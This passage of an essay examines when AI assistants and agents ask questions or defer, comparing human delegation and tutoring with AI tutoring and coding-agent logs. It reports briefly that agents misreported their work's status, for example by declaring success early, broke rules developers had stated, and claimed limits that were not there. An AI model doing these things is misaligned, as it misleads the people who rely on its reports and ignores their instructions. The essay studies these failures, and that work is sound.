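A good record also takes a long time to build. In the earlier dinner example, asking stopped being worthwhile once the risk of a mistake fell below about 8%. To be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate is below that, the manager would need to see 35 correct bookings in a row. At two client dinners a month, that would take nearly a year and a half.

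Even a perfect record may not remove the need for approval. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same AI agent for several tasks. Their average preference for approving its actions was 4.65 for drafting an email and 2.50 to 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. They also trusted the agent less on the email task. The study attributes this to discomfort with actions that can't be undone. The students had no long history with the agent, so they were responding to the task, much as the physician might respond to chest pain.

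### What a track record says about the next task

A supervisor who has watched a trainee do twenty hernia repairs has learned something about how that person will handle a slightly different one. The same inference seems less reliable for an AI. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people who have seen what a model gets right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. People generalised consistently, but their expectations didn't fit the models well. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

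Those models are old, but newer work describes the same difficulty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI lacks some of the processes behind human performance, so our intuitions about how its behavior carries over between tasks are badly off. Human skill doesn't carry over perfectly either, as the surgical ratings show, but it is safer to treat an AI's record as evidence about a narrower range of tasks than a trainee's. For example, 35 perfect bookings at Carlo's are little evidence that an assistant can book a private room for forty.

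*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) suggests that the problem is partly unfamiliarity. People can generalise from fewer observations when a tool behaves as they expect. Most people know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. Managers may likewise learn the pattern of an AI's mistakes, provided the pattern stays the same for long enough.

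It may not, because a developer can replace the model long before the manager has seen 35 bookings. The occupational therapy EPA includes an expiration date for the trust it grants. For an AI, the release of a new model version would be a sensible expiration date, since the earlier successes belong to a different system. The update would cast doubt on the evidence about the assistant, but facts about the people involved would still hold, such as the manager's liking for Carlo's and the client's nut allergy.

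The manager can also test the new model in a way they can't test a new trainee, by giving it the 35 old messages in an afternoon and comparing its choices with the bookings that worked, without phoning any restaurants. This can restore part of the lost record, though it can't show what the model would do with a new kind of request.

### Help that gets in the way

An assistant who knows where to book should just book, but a tutor who knows the answer has to decide whether giving it will help the student learn. With too much help, the student may stop thinking, and with too little, the student may waste an hour or give up. Researchers who study computer tutors call this the *assistance dilemma*.

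LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* identifies how much help to give students as the question underlying a long debate in education between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. LearnLab doesn't expect either side to win, and argues that the best level of help depends on what the student is supposed to learn and how much of it they already know. On this view, no single amount of help is right even within tutoring, and researchers have to work out by experiment how the best amount varies.

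A tutor can't rely only on students asking for help. A student who has misunderstood the problem may not realise it, and some students don't ask for a hint even after several mistakes. The tutor therefore has to decide when to interrupt without being asked.

### When people and models interrupt

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a test of this decision. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays a student and writes out its reasoning. A teacher model, which has the solution, sees the reasoning 50 characters at a time and can either wait for more or send one message, after which the student carries on. The test covers mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each played the teacher.

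Twenty-five online workers also taught the same simulated student, in 150 attempts across 30 of the brain teasers. They intervened in 74% of the attempts, on average 74% of the way through the student's reasoning. The models intervened in 94% of their attempts at the same puzzles, on average 24% of the way through.

In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT changes a few letters at a time into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted after 50 characters, when the student had only begun to describe the puzzle, and explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". One of the human teachers let the student work through the whole list, then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

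Teo and colleagues also ran a version in which the teacher read all the student's reasoning and learned whether the final answer was right before deciding whether and where to step in. The student had got six of the 30 puzzles right without help, so the researchers' counts also show how often teachers intervened on puzzles it would have got right and on puzzles it would have got wrong.

| What the teacher knew | Student would succeed: people / models | Student would fail: people / models |
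|---|---|---|
| The reasoning so far | 37% / 72% | 83% / nearly 100% |
| All the reasoning and the result | 40% / 0% | 89% / 89% |

With full information, people and models stepped in equally often when the student had gone wrong. When the student was right, the models said nothing, while people sometimes praised the answer or corrected a faulty step. The models also waited longer than they had without full information, until 57% of the way through on average, compared with 63% for people. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from how models act when they can't yet tell whether the student will need help, since people mostly waited to find out.

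The difference in what the models and people said is harder to explain away. When they saw only the reasoning so far, the models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% (only six messages) for people. Another 45.1% of the models' messages and 29.7% of people's nearly revealed it. About 7% of people's messages only told the student that it was on the wrong path, and about 5% only confirmed that it was doing well. The models sent neither kind. GPT-5.2 classified the messages, including some of its own.

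The human figures are a limited standard for several reasons. Half of the 25 people had never taught, although those with teaching experience behaved much the same. Teo and colleagues also told the models to teach the student to solve brain teasers "effectively and efficiently", but told the people to help the students solve the problems. For the people, revealing more text took one key press while intervening meant typing a message, so some may have waited because it was easier. The models averaged together also behaved quite differently from each other. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash intervened 37% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B always did. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

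The most important gap is in learning, because the models helped with the problem at hand without clearly making the student better at the next one. Across all three subjects, 25.5% of the models' live interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Teo and colleagues then gave the student a new problem that required the same skill, along with a record of the earlier problem and the teacher's message. Compared with having no record, this changed the student's accuracy by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 on brain teasers, and none of these was a clear effect.

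But the study reports these effects only for the models' messages. INT-BENCH therefore shows that people and models help differently, but not whether people's later, vaguer hints taught the student any more. The researchers could test this by giving the same simulated student the 111 messages that people wrote in the live version. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about children, because a language model doesn't get bored or lose confidence, and its "learning" here consists of having the previous problem in front of it.

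### Tutors who edited an AI's messages

A trial in British schools gives better evidence about what good tutors would change. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on seven weeks in which pupils aged 13 to 15 did mathematics on the online platform Eedi. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them to a chat with a human tutor or a chat in which Google's LearnLM drafted the messages. A tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

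The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the 926 changes they made, 44.3% were mainly about pacing, 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone. Most pacing changes let a pupil move on after finding the right answer. In one case, LearnLM drafted a message congratulating a pupil and asking why the answer was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a short explanation. One tutor described pupils who had the answer and just wanted to know if they could go.

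LearnLM's main fault was asking too many questions, nearly the opposite of the fault in INT-BENCH, where models gave too much away. LearnLM's instructions probably explain much of this, since the researchers had told it to guide pupils with questions and never to give the answer. When a pupil got the answer right, it could either offer to return them to the lesson or "dig deeper". Models can evidently err in either direction, so a tutor's objection to one more question doesn't mean AI tutors in general should ask less.

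These edits avoid one problem with comparing transcripts, because a tutor could approve a message they would not have written themselves. However, a tutor can also approve a message because they are too busy to check it carefully. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once, and a tutor doing that might start to skim. The tutors later found only five factual errors, but they looked only among the drafts they had changed, so the count would miss any error they had approved.

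The trial also measured how well pupils did on the first question of the next topic. They succeeded 66.2% of the time after a supervised LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors could be chance, as the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. It also can't be credited to LearnLM alone, because tutors supervised its sessions. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts, which may have improved their own sessions and narrowed the difference.

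Nobody tested whether the tutors' edits helped. Letting an impatient pupil go might keep them willing to do the next problem, or they might miss an explanation they needed. The edits are a good record of how experienced teachers handle this choice, but only the pupils' later answers could show whether the tutors were right.

### Which measures transfer

The number of questions is the measure least likely to transfer from tutoring to AI assistants, because many of a tutor's questions are tests. An AI that learned from tutors how often to ask questions would end up testing the manager, for example on the purpose of a client dinner.

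The right timing depends on the working relationship. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that models on tool-use tasks gained most from learning a missing goal within the first tenth of the work. An assistant that waited until it was 74% of the way through, as the human teachers in INT-BENCH did, would often have to start again. For a student, some of that wasted work may be the purpose of the exercise. A surgeon supervising a trainee has to consider both the operation and the trainee's learning, and can wait only as long as the patient is safe.

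An answer key still works for tutoring if the scoring changes. In the dinner key, the nut allergy is something the assistant should find out and act on. A tutor's key would list what the student should work out, and a tutor would lose marks for supplying it. Entrustment levels transfer fairly well from apprenticeship to delegation, as long as the record covers one kind of task and one version of the model. They fit tutoring less well, because the student, rather than the tutor, should become more independent.

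Learning outcomes transfer best from human tutoring to AI assistants, because researchers can compare them without deciding how much help, such as how many hints, a tutor should give. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, had an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's earlier mistakes but not the questions on the final test. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

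The working relationship still affects what counts as a good outcome and when to measure it. The manager can judge the dinner on Thursday night. A trainee's progress shows when they run the next dinner with less help, and a student's progress shows when they solve a problem alone. INT-BENCH's immediate gains suggest that measuring a tutor too early would reward giving away answers.

An AI may also have to work out which relationship it is in. "Help me with this spreadsheet" could come from a manager who needs it by noon or from a trainee who has to build the next one alone. A deadline in the message might make this clear. If the relationship is still unclear, the assistant should ask before it starts, because the answer determines whether it should fill in the formulas or explain them.

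## Does a standard set between people carry over to machines?

Suppose the manager replaces the human assistant with an AI and keeps writing "the usual place". The old assistant's habits are still a good guide only if the manager leaves out the same things when writing to the AI, and if questions and mistakes cause about as much trouble as before.

### How people write to a machine

In 1988 Jönsson and Dahlbäck objected to the assumption, behind most AI research on dialogue, that people and computers should talk much as people do with each other. They wondered, for example, whether anyone would bother to be polite to a computer. They had 17 people type to what looked like a computer system for finding library books, getting advice on courses or buying hi-fi equipment. A hidden person wrote the replies and made them sound mechanical. Interviews afterwards showed that none of the participants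 had suspected a person was replying.

Only 13 of the 641 utterances used a pronoun to refer back to something, and only two were indirect requests, both of the "Can you give me" kind. But nearly a quarter of the users' queries were fragments that depended on earlier questions, such as "prerequisites?" after a question about courses, so users still relied on the machine to follow the conversation. Jönsson and Dahlbäck called the work a pilot. They had no conversations between people to compare it with, and the machine's mechanical replies may have encouraged users to phrase their questions in the same way.

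Jönsson and Dahlbäck also review an experiment in which Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner (1987) gave 32 graduate students a statistics program and a hidden human adviser whom the students took for a computer. The students' language was closer to formal writing than to typed conversation between people, although the "computer" hardly ever misunderstood them. According to Jönsson and Dahlbäck, Guindon and colleagues concluded that what users believe about an adviser can shape how they write to it. However, the conversations between people used for comparison came from other researchers' studies, so the different tasks may explain some of the contrast.

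People now have much more experience of talking to computers. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages sent to human service agents with messages sent to a chatbot built on a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity each differed by less than 1%, and those differences could be due to chance.

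When an assistant should ask for clarification depends on how informative and clear the request is. Zhang and Yu illustrate the curt style with "paris next month. flights hotels?", which leaves out no more information than a polite version of the same request. Their result therefore supports the matching argument. But it comes from customer service, where neither kind of agent has a long history with the user, so it is weak evidence about shorthand like "the usual place".

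Zhang and Yu also trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages by what the user wants, on 13,000 opening messages to human agents. They tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding both curter versions and more formal ones of the training messages improved accuracy by 2.9%, though it also roughly tripled the number of examples. Training on only the curt versions lowered accuracy by 2.6%, and training on only the formal ones lowered it by 1.8%. Rewriting the chatbot messages to resemble messages to humans lowered it by 1.9%.

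These are all relative changes. Zhang and Yu don't report the original classifier's accuracy on messages to humans, so the experiment can't show whether it was less accurate on messages to machines, or by how much.

### What changes when the assistant is an AI

An AI may need to handle the manager's message differently from a person who receives the same one. The earlier rule was to ask when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the burden of asking, and both can change when a machine replaces the person.

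An AI has less reason to ask questions when work can be redone quickly and easily. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their sessions with AI coding agents. Half the turns by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took about 20 seconds or less. Anthropic's *Claude Code docs map* lists a way to undo changes by returning to a checkpoint. Suppose that with an AI, a wrong booking takes up 10 minutes instead of 60, and the manager spends most of those 10 noticing the error and explaining it. At a 30% chance of a mistake, the expected loss is now 3 minutes. A question still takes 5, so the AI should go ahead where a human should have asked.

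However, the AI mainly saves its own labour. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59% of the code that agents produced made it into the versions users saved to their projects, and someone had to decide what to do with the rest. If an AI writes a report in 20 seconds but the manager needs half an hour to find a mistake in it, guessing still takes up a lot of the manager's time.

Irreversible actions are a reason for an AI to ask more often than a human assistant would. Either can send an email that nobody can take back, but an AI may send it before the manager has had time to notice. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* tells developers to have agents carry on with authorised work and make routine decisions themselves. It says agents should stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, something blocks them, the user needs to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive.

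Such steps seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on nearly a million actions, assessed by Claude, that were taken by agents customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked before every such action would add less than one question per hundred actions, and it could ask about little else. A developer who only copied the average rate at which human assistants ask questions wouldn't know to concentrate the questions on irreversible actions.

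An AI without workplace memory also needs to ask more questions, because it starts every session like a temp on the first morning. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for cases where a developer corrected a coding agent or objected to what it had done. Problems persisted from one session to the next on the same project. Missing memory is one possible reason, though a difficult project or a demanding developer could produce the same pattern. Saving the answers would be better than asking again each week, and an AI that kept good notes might eventually need to ask less than a forgetful person.

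When many agents share one principal, each should ask fewer questions, because one agent's question can delay an answer to another, as in Wang and colleagues' model of limited attention. Two five-minute questions a day from a single human assistant would be no trouble for a manager, but the same number from each of twenty agents would take three hours and twenty minutes to answer.

It is less clear whether repeating a mistake across many users is a reason for an AI to ask more questions. A popular model with a bad habit may inconvenience a million managers, where a human assistant with the same habit inconveniences one. But the average loss for each manager is the same, and unnecessary questions multiply too.

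Replacing human assistants with an AI does change who suffers from the mistakes. If 5% of managers want something unusual and the AI always makes the usual choice, those managers get the wrong booking every time. The AI should therefore ask more often when it sees signs that a user is unusual. The developer also has a much stronger reason than any single employer to find out whether the default is right, because one correction helps everyone.

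Finally, an AI has no career to protect. If human assistants ask too few questions because they fear looking incompetent, an AI should ask more than they do. But an AI can still misreport the status of its work, as agents did in 22.6% of the misalignment episodes that Tang and colleagues found, for example by declaring success too early. This share grew even as misalignment became less common overall.

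A lack of fear doesn't guarantee useful questions either. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports on a project in which a person used AI agents to speed up low-level code. The agents asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current state. They also claimed 126 times that something was impossible or had reached a limit. The large improvements came after the person's own questions redirected the work or challenged a claimed limit, and none came after a message that supplied missing information. These findings come from only one project.

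### Records of people working with AI

Developers could avoid some of these adjustments by taking their standard from records of people delegating to AI. The people in these records know they are writing to a machine, and the records already reflect the machine's speed and mistakes. In the best-known study of such records, published in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude classify Claude Code sessions because the researchers couldn't read them for privacy reasons.

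Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude's rate of questions rose faster. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and users interrupted in 7.1%.

Anthropic also sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped. The right-hand column applies the distinction between asking and deferring.

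| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Mostly asking or deferring |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Deferring |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Asking |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Asking |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | Asking |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Deferring |

By this count, Claude Code deferred about as often as it asked, and only about one in eight of its stops was for the kind of question that "the usual place" calls for. Its overall rate of stopping therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a human assistant's rate of clarification requests.

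The users' interruptions may better show which questions Claude should have asked. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a question might not have prevented those.

The researchers warn against making too much of how much more often Claude asks questions on complex tasks. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. They didn't test whether the answers improved the work. The result suggests Claude can tell hard tasks from easy ones, but a good assistant also has to know which part of a hard task is unclear.

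Later studies make the numbers look less certain. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, which they note is much lower than Anthropic's figures, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. Anthropic had found the reverse, with Claude stopping to ask more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters who published their sessions, so the two groups of users differ, and the researchers may also have counted questions differently.

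Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Tang and colleagues' analysis, which includes an earlier part of the same logs, suggests that the agents did not need to ask far more questions. The agent misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes they found, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. One agent, for example, took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages.

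In about 12% of episodes (the product of the two figures), the agent misread an incomplete instruction and a question might well have helped. In 38% of episodes, the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated explicitly. Some of these agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. The study counts only problems that developers mentioned in the chat, not those they quietly fixed themselves.

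### Users adapt to the assistant they have

A manager whose AI never asks questions will probably learn to spell out a restaurant booking in full, as in "Carlo's, Thursday, 7:30, four people, one nut allergy". The log then contains a detailed instruction, no questions and a correct booking. A developer who reads it may decide that questions are unnecessary and train the next model not to ask any either. If the first model had asked about everything, the manager might have kept writing "the usual place", and frequent questions would have looked essential to anyone reading the log.

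A standard drawn from an assistant's own logs is circular, because the assistant's habits help produce the logs used to judge them. Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the questions in Claude's logs partly reflect Anthropic's earlier decision about how much Claude should ask. A developer who followed OpenAI's guidance would get different logs, even from users who wanted the same things.

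Such records are hard to interpret, even when they show a clear difference between new and experienced users. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The experienced users may have been less satisfied, but they had also changed how they supervised. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, though it adds that they may also have had harder tasks. The product requires approval by default, so new users might have interrupted more under a different default.

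An experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives more direct evidence that an assistant's questions change what users do next. Participants wrote a follow-up request in 40% of trials when the assistant asked clarifying questions and in 54% when it didn't. When a recommendation broke one of their conditions, they named the error 30% of the time after questions and 38% of the time without them. Someone reading a log would take fewer complaints as a sign of better work, although some of the difference came from mistakes that people didn't point out.

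People also change what they delegate. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. If an assistant asked questions often enough for the October tasks, the same rate may have been too low by April.

Managers and human assistants adapt to each other too, but human assistants have different habits, so researchers can compare them. With AI, thousands of managers may have assistants with the same habits. In the office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never asked more than one question in a session, and its questions tended to be broad, such as what format the user wanted. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions in the sessions where it asked any, and they were more specific. A standard taken from either model's users would partly describe that model. To avoid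 this, a developer would have to vary how readily the same model asks questions, assign the versions to users at random, and compare the results.

### The same managers with both kinds of assistant

Such a trial would show how often one AI should ask questions, but researchers would also need to include human assistants to find out whether the human standard carries over. Dai and colleagues had people and models question the same shopper, but because the shopper was simulated, the questions could not waste its time or interrupt other work.

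A better trial might recruit fifty managers and give each a human assistant for two months and an AI for another two, in random order. Both assistants would have the same files and permissions and handle similar tasks. Someone who didn't know which assistant had done the work would judge it. The researchers would also record how many minutes each manager spent writing instructions, answering questions, checking the work and correcting it.

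During the AI's two months, the researchers would vary how readily it asked questions, from much less often than the human assistant to about as often to much more often. If the human rate produced the best work for the time the manager spent, that would be good evidence that the standard carries over, at least for those tasks. If the AI did just as well with half the questions, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to fix, the human rate would be too high for it. Each setting would need to last several weeks, because a manager needs time to learn what the assistant will ask about and what to put in the instructions.

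The researchers could separate the manager's expectations from the assistant's abilities by adding short tasks in which managers type to an assistant without being able to tell whether it is human. They would tell half the managers that it was a person and the other half that it was an AI, regardless of which it was. If the two groups left different things out of their instructions, the same assistant would need to ask each group different questions.

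The managers would have to be real people, not simulated ones. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% conflicted with it. In one typical failure, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed all four times.

After the trial, managers would still have to decide how to weigh time saved against mistakes. If an AI saved a manager half an hour a week but got one more dinner in twenty wrong, some managers would accept that and others would want the human assistant back.
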